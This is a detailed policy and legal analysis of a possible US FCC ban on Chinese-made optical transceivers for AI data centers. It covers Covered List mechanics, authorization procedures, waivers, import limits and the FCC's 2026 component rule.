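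The manufacturer would also have a lot to lose. Cignal AI estimates that American hyperscalers account for more than 60% of Innolight's business, and they would almost certainly stop buying from it if sabotage were proven. That makes sabotage unlikely in normal times. It would be more plausible in a war or a severe crisis over Taiwan, if Beijing ordered a company to cooperate and no longer cared about the company's sales.

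The FCC cited a real case of hardware sabotage, a 2022 attack that used malware called AcidRain to wipe satellite modems in Europe. The attackers got in through the satellite operator's management network, not through tampering at the factory. The case is good evidence that attackers will disable communications equipment on a large scale, but little evidence about whether a manufacturer would plant a fault in advance.

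China could also disrupt American data centers by refusing to sell modules to the United States. Two equipment vendors who spoke anonymously to Fierce Network guessed that the government's real aim might be to remove this chokepoint. Their guess fits the recent listings of routers and inverters, in which the agencies cited supply chain weakness as well as cybersecurity. Supply is also a more solid concern than spying, since nobody disputes that American companies depend heavily on Chinese modules. However, a ban would itself cut off some of the supply that the government fears losing.

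### The Huawei comparison

Administration officials who favor a tougher line on China want to avoid a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment became deeply embedded in American telecom networks before the government acted. Cignal AI called the comparison "spurious". Huawei sold complete network equipment with its own management connections, while a transceiver depends on a host device made by another company. Cignal AI is right about the technical risk, because someone who controls a mobile network's central equipment can do much more than someone who controls a transceiver.

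The comparison is more useful as a warning about the cost of waiting. Cignal AI estimated that American companies had installed about $150 million of Huawei equipment, yet Congress provided about $5 billion to help carriers, many of them small and rural, replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Removing a part can cost far more than its original price when engineers must replace whole systems and keep the network running.

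Transceivers should be easier to remove. They plug into standard sockets, and data centers replace them as they move to faster networks. Finding enough factories elsewhere to make the replacements would be harder. Cignal AI thinks other manufacturers would need years to replace the Chinese suppliers' output.

It is also late to argue that a ban would prevent entrenchment, because eight of the ten largest transceiver suppliers are already Chinese, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A ban on new models could still stop Chinese companies from dominating the next generation. Cignal AI expects 3.2-terabit modules to enter production in 2028, with Innolight among the leading makers.

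A ban limited to new models would let companies keep using older ones, a feature of the Huawei case that security hawks dislike. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington think tank, told the FCC that older equipment from listed companies had much the same capabilities as newly banned models and could still receive firmware updates, communicate remotely and send data to its manufacturer. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) raised the problem again in April, noting that companies could still use older equipment because the FCC had already authorized it.

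The same objection applies to transceivers, at least to the risk of sabotage. If Chinese modules are dangerous, those already installed in American data centers are dangerous too, and a ban on future models would not remove them. The policy makes more sense as a way to reduce dependence gradually than as a response to an immediate threat.

### China's response

China's embassy rejected the accusations, urging Washington to "stop smearing Chinese companies and threatening them with sanctions" and to listen to businesses in both countries, according to Tom's Hardware. In the quoted remarks, the embassy did not discuss how transceivers work or offer American buyers a way to check them.

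The companies said even less about security. Innolight pointed out that the FCC had issued no document, and Eoptolink said it was watching the situation but could not verify the report, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026). Another Chinese supplier, TFC, said it was assessing the possible impact. A company cannot easily answer an accusation that the government has not formally made, but these companies could have addressed the general concern about firmware.

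Chinese state media focused on the harm to the United States. Science and Technology Daily's *Banning New Chinese-made Optical Transceivers Is a Blunder*, published on 14 August, argued that American firms could not replace the Chinese supply within 12 to 24 months. The article did not address the claims about spying or sabotage. Its argument may help supporters of a ban, who can cite this dependence as a reason to act.

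China could retaliate by restricting the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in many electronics. Cignal AI noted that such restrictions could cut off important materials and parts for optical equipment, including the isolators that protect lasers from reflected light. The restrictions would also hurt transceiver makers outside China, the companies that American buyers would need most after a ban.

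## How a listing stops imports

A Covered List entry stops imports indirectly, by making a product ineligible for equipment authorization. The FCC proposed this restriction in June 2021. That November, Congress made it mandatory in the Secure Equipment Act, identifying the FCC's proceeding by docket number. The FCC adopted the rules in 2022.

The bar is in section 2.903 of the FCC's regulations (eCFR, *Equipment Authorization Procedures*). Under section 2.911, applicants for certification must sign a statement that the bar does not apply to their device. If the list changes while an application is pending, the applicant must sign a new statement before approval. A transceiver listing that took effect immediately would therefore also stop pending applications.

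Two more rules block the sale and import of unauthorized devices. Section 2.803 prohibits marketing a device without the authorization it needs, which includes advertising it and importing it for sale. According to the FCC's general rule for such devices in the eCFR, this prohibition is based on section 302 of the Communications Act. A cloud company that imports modules for its own data centers might fall outside section 2.803 because it isn't importing them for sale, but it would still have to satisfy section 2.1204, which sets the conditions for importing any radio frequency device.

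Section 2.1204 allows some imports of unauthorized devices, including up to 4,000 units of a model for testing or product development, goods for re-export, and equipment for the federal government. The FCC said in 2022 that covered equipment could not use exemptions from the authorization requirement. But in the August 7 notice it acknowledged that section 2.1204 does not distinguish covered equipment from other devices, and it proposed cutting the testing allowance for covered equipment to 40 units. Even 4,000 modules are less than 1% of what a cluster of 100,000 accelerators could need, so the testing exception would help engineers evaluate Chinese modules but would not allow enough imports to supply a data center.

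US Customs and Border Protection checks shipments at the border. In July the FCC noted that customs officers could easily spot and seize goods without a required FCC ID, the code that identifies a certified model, if suppliers had to print it on the packaging. The FCC did not adopt that requirement, which would not help with transceivers if they have no FCC ID. Whether they have one depends on the type of authorization they use.

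### Certification and self-declaration

Certification is mainly for devices that transmit by radio, such as phones. The Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC) is mainly for equipment that emits radio energy only as a by-product, such as computers. Differences between the two procedures would affect how well a transceiver ban worked.

| | Certification | SDoC |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the device | An approved outside body, acting for the FCC | The supplier itself |
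| Who is responsible | The holder of the approval, who may be abroad but needs a US agent to receive legal papers | A company or person in the United States, often the importer |
| Testing | An accredited laboratory that the FCC recognizes | The supplier or a laboratory it chooses, with some restrictions on ownership |
| Public record | An entry in the FCC's database | None |
| Identification | An FCC ID | A compliance statement that comes with the product |
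| Statement about the Covered List | Part of the application | Kept in the supplier's own files |

SDoC depends on the supplier's honesty, which the FCC trusts less than it once did. When the agency decided in 1996 not to collect filings, it assumed that competent laboratories would test devices properly. In July 2026 it said it could no longer assume this. Over the previous year it had removed 28 entities from the authorization system for improper conduct or security risks.

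A company identified on the Covered List as a producer cannot use SDoC. Sections 2.906(d) and 2.907(c) require it to get certification for all its equipment, even products that would normally need no authorization. If the FCC listed Innolight by name, an Innolight product outside the scope of the entry would still need certification. A listing based on production location does not currently have this effect on the companies whose products it covers.

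The FCC already bars laboratories that belong to a "prohibited entity" from doing the tests for SDoC, and its definition of that term includes every company on the Section 1260H list. The Chinese transceiver producer that the Pentagon added to that list in June 2026 would therefore have to send new models to an outside laboratory, even though its products are not on the Covered List.

### Which procedure a transceiver needs

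A pluggable transceiver most likely needs SDoC, but the FCC's rules do not explicitly settle the question. A manufacturer could argue that a module needs no authorization of its own.

Part 15 of the rules covers unlicensed devices that emit radio energy. It defines a digital device as one that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles per second, and an 800-gigabit module far exceeds that threshold. Section 15.101, in eCFR's *Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators*, requires certification or SDoC before anyone markets such devices, unless an exemption applies. A module has no radio transmitter, so it would ordinarily go through SDoC, as computers and their accessories do, though its supplier could choose certification.

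None of the exempt devices in section 15.103, as FindLaw reproduces it, resembles a data center transceiver. The exemptions include digital devices used only in vehicles, appliances or industrial control systems, and devices that consume no more than six billionths of a watt, far less than the several watts a transceiver consumes.

A manufacturer would do better to argue that a module is only a part of the switch. Part 15's technical standards generally do not apply to subassemblies of a digital device unless someone markets them as part of a complete system. FindLaw's *Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators* defines subassemblies to include devices "enclosed solely within the enclosure housing the digital device". A module slides into a slot in the switch, so it could arguably qualify.

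But that definition excludes peripherals, and a pluggable module is probably a peripheral. Under section 15.3(r), even a device inside a computer or switch can be a peripheral if it connects that machine to an external one by wire or cable. A transceiver fits this description because it connects its switch to another machine by fiber-optic cable. Customers also buy modules separately and can move them from one switch to another.

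The subassembly argument is stronger for optical parts that a manufacturer builds permanently into a switch. The FCC sometimes treats transceivers as parts too. In its August 7 notice, it named transceivers and semiconductors as examples of "critical components" whose origin applicants might have to disclose. But that proposal concerns the contents of finished products and does not determine what a supplier must do to sell a module separately.

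### What happens if modules are exempt

Section 2.903 applies to covered equipment even if it would otherwise need no authorization, so a manufacturer could not avoid the effects of a listing by convincing the FCC that its modules were exempt.

An exemption could even leave the manufacturer worse off, because an SDoC authorization survives the listing and an exempt model never had one. On a literal reading of the rules, a listing could stop sales of exempt modules that had been on the market for years. Reuters' sources described a ban on new models only, so the FCC might need to address existing exempt modules in the listing or in later guidance.

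The import rules separately exclude subassemblies and parts. According to the January 2025 text in FindLaw's *Exclusions*, this exclusion does not apply to a device that is essentially complete or is itself subject to FCC marketing rules. A transceiver in its metal case, ready to plug in, appears essentially complete. An importer could still argue that the exclusion covers bare optical parts.

### Telling old models from new ones

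If a ban spares older models, customs officers and buyers need to know which ones those are. For certified devices this is fairly easy, because the FCC publishes each approval with its date. But an SDoC involves no public filing or FCC ID, so nobody outside the companies can look up which 800-gigabit modules had an SDoC on a given day, or whether a manufacturer treated its modules as exempt.

Section 2.938 requires the supplier to keep evidence of compliance. This includes test records that show when the testing took place and a signed statement that, when the supplier first imported or marketed the equipment, no company identified on the Covered List had produced it. The statement does not cover the place of manufacture, so it would be of little use in enforcing a listing based on where equipment is produced. The FCC can demand these records, and a supplier that does not provide them within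 21 days risks a fine.

A customs officer could inspect the compliance statement that must accompany an SDoC device. It names the product and the responsible party in the United States, but the officer has no central database to check it against. The FCC's logo is even weaker evidence because its use is optional. The FCC says customs officials have sent it many inquiries about devices that carry the logo but appear to be unauthorized.

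A dishonest supplier could exploit this by selling a redesigned module under an old model number or by backdating its test records. Large cloud companies would probably not want to take part, since they could lose a supplier in the middle of a building project. Smaller resellers might be harder to police.

The FCC proposed in the August 7 notice to give every SDoC device a public registration number. If registration began before transceivers were listed, the FCC would have a record of the models already on the market. Otherwise, it would still have to rely on suppliers' own records to decide which models predated the listing.

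### Changes to an approved model

Older models stay authorized after a listing because the Secure Equipment Act stops new approvals without canceling existing ones. A certification normally has no expiry date. But an authorization covers only units identical to the one the supplier tested, apart from normal manufacturing variation and changes the FCC allows.

The FCC calls these allowed changes to certified devices "permissive changes". A Class I change does not worsen the radio characteristics that the manufacturer reported, and it generally requires no filing. A Class II change worsens them but keeps the device within the FCC's limits, and the manufacturer must report the change. Larger changes require a new certification.

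In October 2025 the FCC stopped allowing permissive changes to covered equipment. In July 2026 it clarified that the prohibition also applies to a change that would turn an uncovered device into a covered one. In the FCC's example, a manufacturer whose drone was made in the United States when it was certified cannot later move production abroad under the same approval. If a transceiver listing applied only to modules made in China, a company similarly could not move production of an approved module from Thailand to China under the same approval.

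How this works for SDoC is less clear. A supplier must re-evaluate a device if a change makes its emissions worse, but it files no application. The provisions on permissive changes mostly concern certified equipment, so a transceiver supplier could argue that they do not apply to its modules. In July, however, the FCC described the prohibition as covering changes to the "design, circuitry or construction" of any authorized device, so relying on the narrower reading would be risky.

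### Waivers for software updates

Software updates can count as permissive changes, which are prohibited for listed equipment. Listing foreign-made drones therefore also blocked security fixes for drones that people already owned. DJI told the FCC that blocking such updates would make its products and US airspace less safe.

The FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology waived the rule for drones on 21 January 2026, a month after they were listed, and for routers on the day they were listed. The waivers allow software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". In May the office extended the waivers to January 2029 and expanded them to cover updates that count as Class II changes.

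The FCC has been more cautious about hardware. Since May it has granted AT&T, the cable industry group NCTA and the router maker Sercomm one-year waivers that let manufacturers replace certain parts in older consumer routers. It cited unavoidable supply shortages and the need to keep broadband available. A cloud company could make a similar case for an older transceiver whose parts were running out, but it would have to persuade the FCC that supplying a data center was as important to the public as keeping households online.

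The FCC has proposed making the software waivers permanent for all previously authorized covered equipment. The Secure Equipment Act forbids the agency to approve applications for such equipment, so the proposal would not treat minor updates as applications. It would allow security fixes and updates needed to keep existing functions working or to stay compatible with supported systems.

The FCC also asked whether to allow minor hardware changes. A replacement part would have to go in the same place as the old one, add no new capability, and not be a foreign substitute for an American part. The proposal appears to contain a drafting error, because the FCC introduced these conditions as applying to equipment listed by where it is made, but one of them limits the changes to equipment listed by who makes it. Until the FCC corrects this, a transceiver manufacturer could not know whether the provision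 applied to it.

A transceiver waiver would raise two further problems. The reference to "consumers" fits home routers better than equipment in a cloud company's data center. A waiver would also create a risk of sabotage by letting the company that US officials distrust keep supplying firmware for modules already in use, although refusing one would leave known flaws unfixed. The FCC asked for comments on whether allowing updates has national security drawbacks.

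### An 800-gigabit module before and after a listing

Suppose a Chinese company makes an 800-gigabit module and its American importer completes an SDoC in 2025. Suppose also that the FCC later lists all foreign-made transceivers, on terms similar to those for routers.

On the day of the listing, the importer can still bring in identical units of this module, and data centers can still buy and use them. The importer should keep its 2025 test records safe, because they may be the only proof that the model is old enough to import.

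Six months later, the manufacturer releases firmware that fixes a security flaw. The update changes no circuitry and probably doesn't affect the module's emissions. Operators could install it without legal risk under a waiver like the one for routers, if the waiver's wording covered data centers. Without a waiver, the update would be unlawful for a certified module and legally uncertain for one with an SDoC.

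The manufacturer then replaces the signal processor with a newer one that uses less power. This changes the circuitry and may change the emissions, so the module is no longer identical to the one the importer tested. It would need a new authorization, which it could not get while on the Covered List. Using an American processor would not by itself make the module eligible, because the module would still be foreign-made.

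The importer could keep selling the original version as long as the manufacturer could get the old processor. To sell the new version, the companies would need a hardware waiver or a Conditional Approval. Protection for older models could therefore end when a chip supplier stops making a part, even if the FCC takes no further action.

Buyers may move to newer transceivers before that happens. *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, a guide from the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide, says a new generation comes out about every 18 months. It rates the risk to existing 800-gigabit products as low, to new variants of them as uncertain, and to 1.6-terabit modules as high. The company sells transceivers and benefits when buyers look for other sources, but its ratings are consistent with the FCC's rules.

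### Stopping imports of older models

The FCC can also stop imports of models it has already authorized, but this requires a separate decision. The FCC (2025) created this power in the order that ended permissive changes for covered equipment. The power applies only to equipment on the Covered List, so transceivers would have to be listed first.

Under section 2.939(e), the Office of Engineering and Technology acts together with the Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau. The two must first announce which devices they want to restrict. They must also assess the security risk and the effects on the economy and supply chains, giving particular weight to the national security determination behind the listing. The public then has at least 30 days to comment before the two offices decide and explain their reasons.

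The FCC calls the result a limitation. A limitation ends imports and sales but leaves the authorization in place, so owners may keep using the equipment. Revoking an authorization completely is usually harder because the FCC must follow the same procedure it uses to revoke a radio station's license, which can involve a hearing.

The FCC first used the new power on 26 June 2026, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing* (2026). The agency stopped imports and sales of previously authorized telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and of security products from Kaspersky. For Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, the prohibition covered equipment for certain uses, such as public safety and the surveillance of critical infrastructure.

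The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) said the FCC had revoked the companies' authorizations, although legally the agency had only limited them. The think tank pointed out that the decision did not cover more recent additions to the list, such as DJI's products and foreign-made routers. Several of the companies had been unable to get new models approved since 2022 but could still sell older ones for more than three years. Older transceivers could get a similarly long grace period, or the FCC could act much sooner now that the procedure exists.

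In July the FCC proposed two restrictions on drones, which it had listed seven months earlier. The first, *Seeking Comment on Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (UAS is the agency's term for drones), names nine companies. The FCC suspects eight of them sell copies of equipment from companies named in the 2024 defense law, mainly DJI. The ninth, XAG, makes agricultural drones in China. Imports and sales would have to stop within 30 days of the final decision's publication.

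The second proposal covers foreign-made drones that the FCC considers "military grade", whoever makes them. This includes drones that weigh at least 55 pounds, carry thermal cameras or fly in coordinated light shows. Companies would have 180 days to stop importing and selling them. Neither proposal would affect drones that people already own, and both make exceptions for federal use and for commercial testing and product development.

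Banning older transceivers would be much harder to justify on economic grounds. The FCC tentatively concluded that the first drone proposal would do little economic harm because none of the nine companies appeared in major market rankings. Innolight, by contrast, leads its market, and its products would be hard to replace quickly. The FCC could still decide that the security risk mattered more, but it would have to assess the shortage openly and consider comments from the cloud companies. It would not have to do either before listing new models.

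The FCC would also have to identify the older modules without using FCC IDs, which it used to identify many of the drones. The rule lets it describe devices by class or type, so it could, for example, restrict all covered modules above a certain speed, much as it proposed to restrict drones by weight and capability.

Getting information from Chinese manufacturers could also be difficult. When the FCC sent questions to XAG in April, the company asked for more time, saying Chinese export control law might prevent it from answering some of them without permission from the Ministry of Commerce. A transceiver manufacturer could face the same conflict if the FCC asked for design or production records.

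## The July 2026 component rule and the August 7 notice

On 22 July 2026, thirteen days before the Reuters story, all three FCC commissioners voted for FCC 26-50. It combines an order, whose rules on components are final and took effect in October, with the August 7 notice, which only proposes rules and asks for comments. Neither bans Chinese transceivers, but the order already restricts some of the parts that can go inside one, and it could widen the effect of a later transceiver listing.

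The order closed what the FCC calls the component part loophole. Huawei could not get new telecommunications equipment authorized, but another company could get approval for a device with Huawei chips. In a summary released on the day of the vote, the FCC (2026) said it first proposed closing this loophole in 2021. It took an initial step in October 2025, when it banned devices containing certain radio modules from companies on the Covered List.

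### Which parts count

The new rule applies to "logic-bearing hardware components", which can range from a single chip to a complete system. Under the FCC's definition, a part qualifies if it generates and uses timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles per second and uses digital techniques, or if it generates and uses radio frequency energy to process data, which includes storing and transferring it.

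Several industry groups had complained that the term was too vague, so the FCC took most of the wording from its existing definition of a "digital device", which manufacturers already know. The main difference is that the new term also includes parts that transmit by radio. The FCC chose 9,000 cycles per second because that is the lowest frequency at which it regulates radio interference, and it wanted to stay within its legal authority over devices that can cause interference.

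Housings, simple resistors, bare battery cells, and plain cables and connectors do not count. A battery management system probably would, because it contains control logic.

A complete optical transceiver easily qualifies, and its signal processor and microcontroller each qualify separately. A cable between two machines is exempt if it is plain copper, but not if it has signal-processing chips in its ends.

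The laser and photodetector are harder to classify. A laser that only supplies steady light has no logic, so it resembles the simple parts that the FCC excluded. A photodetector has no logic either, but it produces a data-carrying electrical signal that varies billions of times a second, so someone could argue that it meets the second test. The FCC left such questions to its Office of Engineering and Technology.

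### Device X and Entity A

The FCC gave the example of a Covered List entry for "Device X produced by Entity A". Under the old rules, the FCC would refuse to authorize a Device X produced by Entity A. Now it also refuses any Device X that contains a logic-bearing part from Entity A, "no matter who produced the rest of Device X". The test is whether the FCC would have to refuse the device if Entity A had made all of it.

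The rule does not affect equipment if the list includes only a company's services, so the Chinese telephone companies listed for their services do not trigger it. For companies such as Hikvision, whose equipment is listed only for certain uses, the FCC will not authorize the relevant devices until it has approved the company's plan to prevent those uses.

Under guidance from 2025, a company "produces" a part if it has substantial responsibility for any major stage, such as design or assembly, and one product can have several producers. A chip that Huawei designed and another company manufactured could therefore count as produced by Huawei, although the FCC has said that it did not intend the origin of a design to be decisive on its own.

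### A switch with a Huawei transceiver

The Covered List includes telecommunications equipment from Huawei and its subsidiaries and affiliates. A data center switch made by Huawei would almost certainly fall under that entry. By the Device X reasoning, no company can now get a new authorization for a switch with a Huawei transceiver built into it, even if the switch was designed and made in the United States. The prohibition applies to SDoC, the usual procedure for switches, as well as to certification.

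But most transceivers are removable, and none of the FCC's examples involves a removable part. A manufacturer could get a switch authorized with empty sockets, and the customer could plug in the modules later. The component rule would probably not stop this, since it restricts what the FCC authorizes, not what customers install. The gap is small for Huawei modules because the FCC already refuses to authorize new ones and also stopped imports of older ones in June.

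The rule may matter more for transceivers that other companies make with Huawei chips. A module probably counts as telecommunications equipment, and if it does, a new model with a signal processor from Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon cannot get authorization. A Huawei laser alone might not prevent authorization, because it might not count as logic-bearing.

Switches and modules that already have authorization can stay on the market, but their manufacturers cannot add a Huawei chip to them later. The FCC also exempted applications that were pending when the rule took effect, unless the applicant changes a logic-bearing part. It extended this exemption to SDoC, which is puzzling because a supplier using SDoC files no application. A company halfway through testing a switch in October may have had nothing to show that it qualified.

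The FCC expected few companies to need to redesign their products. It cited a market research page on leading transceiver makers, including Innolight, and noted that none of them was on the Covered List. If a major transceiver maker were added to the list by name, that reasoning would no longer hold. The FCC estimated one-time costs of up to $300 million, almost entirely for changes that online marketplaces must make to display FCC IDs. It gave no separate figure for replacing components.

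### The first two blocked products

The FCC first used the component rule on 22 October, nine days after it took effect, to ban two devices. Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, reported that they were a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera, both with HiSilicon chips. The FCC noted in its announcement that HiSilicon advertises its products as "designed for the surveillance market" and promotes their ability to detect human faces.

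These were easy cases, because Huawei's video surveillance equipment is on the list and the advertising made the chips' purpose clear. They show that the FCC will enforce the rule against small parts inside another company's product, but they give little indication of how the agency would treat a signal processor that only cleans up a stream of bits.

Manufacturers may struggle to find out which suppliers to avoid. According to *Covered List Roundup*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, there is no central list of the companies whose components trigger the ban. The Covered List entry for Huawei includes its subsidiaries and affiliates, which buyers have to identify themselves. Georgia Tech keeps such a list for its own purchasing. It names HiSilicon Optoelectronics and the Centre for Integrated Photonics, but the university compiled its Huawei entries from business databases and the company's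 2017 annual report.

### Named companies and places of production

The component rule applies only to parts from companies identified on the Covered List. In paragraph 37 of the order, the FCC said the rule does not apply to parts from a company whose products are on the list only because of where they are made. For example, a Taiwanese company that makes consumer routers can still supply chips for an American switch.

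The FCC took a similar approach when it listed routers. According to the National Law Review, a router otherwise produced in the United States does not become covered equipment just because it contains foreign parts, unless one of them is a covered modular transmitter. That exception concerns radio modules, so it would not apply to an optical transceiver.

The wording of a transceiver listing would therefore determine how far the component rule extends it. The table applies the Device X example to three possible listings, with Company A as a Chinese transceiver maker.

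| Covered List entry | New module from another company with Company A's signal processor | New switch from another company with Company A's module built in |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment made by Company A | No authorization | No authorization |
| Optical transceivers made by Company A | No authorization | Component rule does not apply |
| Optical transceivers made in any foreign country | Component rule does not apply | Component rule does not apply |

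The middle row follows from the FCC's test. If only Company A's transceivers were on the list, Company A could still get a switch authorized, and so could anyone who built Company A's transceiver into a switch. The last row covers only the component rule. Under the definition in the listing, a module assembled in America might still count as foreign because of its parts.

The security agencies could close these gaps with a broader determination. After a Commerce Department finding, for instance, the FCC listed equipment with built-in Kaspersky security software, regardless of who made the equipment. The agencies could write a similar entry for equipment that contains certain transceivers.

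### The powers the FCC claims

The Secure Equipment Act applies only to equipment on the Covered List, and a switch from an unlisted company is not on the list merely because it contains a Huawei part. The FCC therefore needed another legal basis for the component rule. It called the rule "generally consistent" with the Covered List laws and also claimed "independent authority" under the Communications Act.

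The FCC begins its argument with section 302, which lets it regulate devices that could cause radio interference, "consistent with the public interest, convenience, and necessity". It reasons that the public interest includes national security, and cites court decisions on Chinese telecommunications companies in support. On this view, once a device emits enough radio energy to fall under section 302, the FCC may also consider whether the device is a security risk.

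The FCC then relies on three parts of section 303:

- Section 303(g) tells it to encourage "the larger and more effective use of radio in the public interest". The FCC argues that radio use is not effective if it involves dangerous devices.
- Section 303(e) lets it regulate equipment with respect to its "external effects", which the FCC takes to include effects on national security.
- Section 303(r) lets it make the rules it needs to carry out its duties.

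It adds that Congress created the agency partly for national defense and for the safety of life and property.

The last source is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 law that requires telephone and internet carriers to make lawful wiretaps possible. Section 105 requires carriers to ensure that nobody can activate a wiretap on their premises without lawful authorization. The FCC, which makes the rules for carrying this out, argues that carriers can more easily prevent illegal interception if compromised equipment never enters their networks.

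These arguments are stronger for a Wi-Fi router than for an optical transceiver. A transceiver's radio energy is only a by-product, so it is hard to argue that banning one makes the use of radio more effective. CALEA applies to carriers and would do little to support a ban on modules inside a company's private AI cluster. Section 302 is the strongest basis, because a transceiver does emit radio energy. But the harm that officials fear is unrelated to interference, so the Section 302 argument depends on how much the "public interest" lets the FCC consider.

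In July the FCC tied its component rule to determinations that other bodies had made. A transceiver ban without such a determination would require a bolder reading of the Communications Act.

### The December 2025 notice and foreign adversaries

The component rule grew out of a notice that the FCC adopted in October 2025 and published that December. In it, the FCC sought comment on "modular transmitters and component parts in relation to covered equipment". According to the July order, the FCC asked whether to ban devices containing logic-bearing hardware, firmware or software from companies on the Covered List, and how to identify those parts precisely. It also asked what detailed component reports would cost and how much time the industry would need.

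The FCC took the phrase "logic-bearing" from a 2023 filing by Team Telecom, a group of federal agencies that advises it on foreign involvement in American telecommunications. In its July account of the earlier questions, the FCC mentioned none specifically about optical transceivers. Commenters brought up transceivers.

In the December notice, the FCC also asked about the Hudson Institute's proposal for a broader ban. It would have covered equipment with logic-bearing parts from any company that a foreign adversary owns or controls, or that is subject to its jurisdiction or direction. The US government classes China as a foreign adversary, so the ban would have covered equipment with such parts from Innolight or Eoptolink without any finding about either company. Because of the word "jurisdiction", it might also have covered equipment with parts from a Western company's Chinese subsidiary.

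In July the FCC declined to adopt this ban, saying there was "minimal record evidence" to support it. Several commenters, including CTIA and the navigation company Garmin, had described serious practical problems. A manufacturer can check a chip supplier's name against the Covered List, imperfect as that is, but under the broader ban it would have had to investigate who controlled every supplier. The FCC also cited its decision in answering critics of the component rule, arguing that the narrower version removed many of their legal and practical concerns.

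The FCC kept the question of a broader ban open and reserved the right to act "in a future Report and Order in this proceeding". A report and order is a final decision, so the FCC seems to think it could adopt the broader ban without proposing it again. It would still need better evidence than it had in July. A determination on Chinese transceivers could supply some, at least for transceivers themselves.

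### Sectors, certification and registration

In the August 7 notice, the FCC proposed dividing the Covered List into producer-based and production-location entries, which its website would show in two columns. It also introduced the term "Covered List sector", meaning all products of the type named in a production-location entry, wherever they are made. If the FCC listed foreign-made transceivers, an American-made transceiver would belong to the sector even though the ban did not apply to it.

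Every new device in such a sector would need certification, even if it would otherwise qualify for SDoC or need no authorization. This would be a large change for transceivers. A company making modules in Texas would have to get each new model tested by an accredited laboratory and approved by an outside body. The resulting FCC IDs would help customs officers identify new modules, but not older ones.

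The extra testing could slow down the American and allied suppliers that buyers would need most after a ban. Laboratories may also be harder to find. *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reported on 29 October that the FCC had voted to stop Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the American market. In the August 7 notice, the FCC asked whether it should exempt products with a Conditional Approval or enough American content, or require certification only for goods from foreign adversary countries. It also had little idea of the workload, asking whether the requirement would affect something like 10,000 or 100,000 products a year.

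Certified equipment would also need a "liable party" in the United States, usually the importer if the product is made abroad. The liable party would share full legal responsibility with the approval holder, so the FCC could pursue either for a violation. SDoC already requires a responsible party in the United States, so the proposal would affect transceivers mainly if they had to move to certification.

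Products that continued to use SDoC, including most switches, would need only the proposed public registration, without the outside review that certification involves.

### Lists of parts

The FCC proposed that applicants for certification submit hardware and software bills of materials, which are signed lists of everything in a product. Applicants would name each component's producer and place of production, show how much of the product's component value came from each country, and report any change within 30 days. For a transceiver, the lists might show an American signal processor made in Taiwan, a Japanese laser and final assembly in Thailand.

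A case from July shows why the FCC wants this information. The agency accused a drone company, Odyssey Robot, of trying to avoid the ban on foreign drones by falsely claiming that it made its own in the United States. The FCC's staff found out only because the company had named an American assembler, which no rule required it to do, and the assembler denied assembling the drones.

The FCC estimated that a hardware list would cost up to $10,000 per product and a software list less than $5,000 per program. It also estimated that about half of the equipment submitted for authorization already met the proposed requirements. It asked whether to adopt a cheaper alternative that would require information only about a few critical components, including optical transceivers. Under that option, a company seeking certification for a product with a built-in transceiver would have to report who made the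 transceiver and where.

That alternative might give the FCC less information about data centers than it appears to, because the agency described the lists as part of a certification application, and switches normally go through SDoC instead. The list for a switch sold with empty sockets would also include no transceivers. The FCC would learn much more if transceivers became a Covered List sector, because each new module would then need its own application.

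### Rebranded modules

Rebranding is common in the transceiver business, where a switch company may sell another company's modules under its own name. The FCC already treats rebranded covered equipment as covered, but it may not know who the original manufacturer was. The FCC asked whether to require a signed list of everyone who produced a device. The list would include every entity involved in design, development, manufacture or assembly, according to *The FCC Looks Inside the Box*, a briefing by the law firm Dickinson Wright.

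The FCC gave the example of Eken, a maker of video doorbells. In February 2024, security researchers revealed that hackers could view video from Eken's cameras, and an FCC commissioner wrote to retailers about them. Twelve days after those letters, a company called Converge Beauty obtained new FCC IDs for electrically identical doorbells without submitting new test reports, using paperwork that Eken's employees had signed.

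The FCC also proposed putting its broad definition of "produced by" into its rules. Eagle Electronics, an American maker of communications modules, wanted an exception for products based on a foreign design if an American company has exclusive control over later design work and firmware, blocks outside updates, and gets an independent security review. Its competitor Telit Cinterion wanted the definition to cover any company that designs or supplies a device, signs its firmware, or controls its updates.

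For transceivers, the choice could decide whether an American company may license a Chinese design and build the modules in the United States. Eagle's version would allow this under strict conditions. Under Telit Cinterion's version, the Chinese designer would still count as a producer, so the American-built modules could not get authorization if the Covered List named that designer's transceivers.

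### Other parts, imports and updates

The FCC also proposed to ban devices containing any component from a company on the Covered List, whether or not the component contains logic. The proposal would settle the question about Huawei lasers. But in the order adopted the same day, the FCC rejected such a ban because it would force companies to trace thousands of components and could cause shortages. The agency also asked whether it has the authority to ban screws and nails. As an alternative, it suggested a presumption against devices containing these companies' components, which an applicant could overcome by showing that the component posed no unacceptable risk.

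In the August 7 notice, the FCC asked separately about firmware and software from companies on the list. A ban on such code could affect a transceiver made entirely by an unlisted company if a listed company had written its firmware. In July the FCC had declined to include firmware and software in the component rule, citing a lack of support and the difficulty of enforcement.

For covered equipment, the FCC would replace the general import exceptions with a short list. The list would include the smaller testing allowance, the existing exceptions for re-export and federal use, and a new one for developing products for the government. A cloud company could keep importing older modules that have a valid authorization, but no exception would cover new ones for its own data centers. The FCC also asked whether to end the exception for personal use, which is limited to three devices and would hardly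 matter for transceivers.

The FCC corrected errors in the order and notice on 13 August but left a contradiction in the proposed rules on updates. In the FCC's *Erratum* (2026), the revised section 2.932 would allow firmware updates only for equipment in a producer-based listing. The revised section 2.1043 has no such limit and would also allow hardware updates. If the FCC listed foreign-made transceivers, section 2.1043 would allow a security fix for an older module, but section 2.932 would not.

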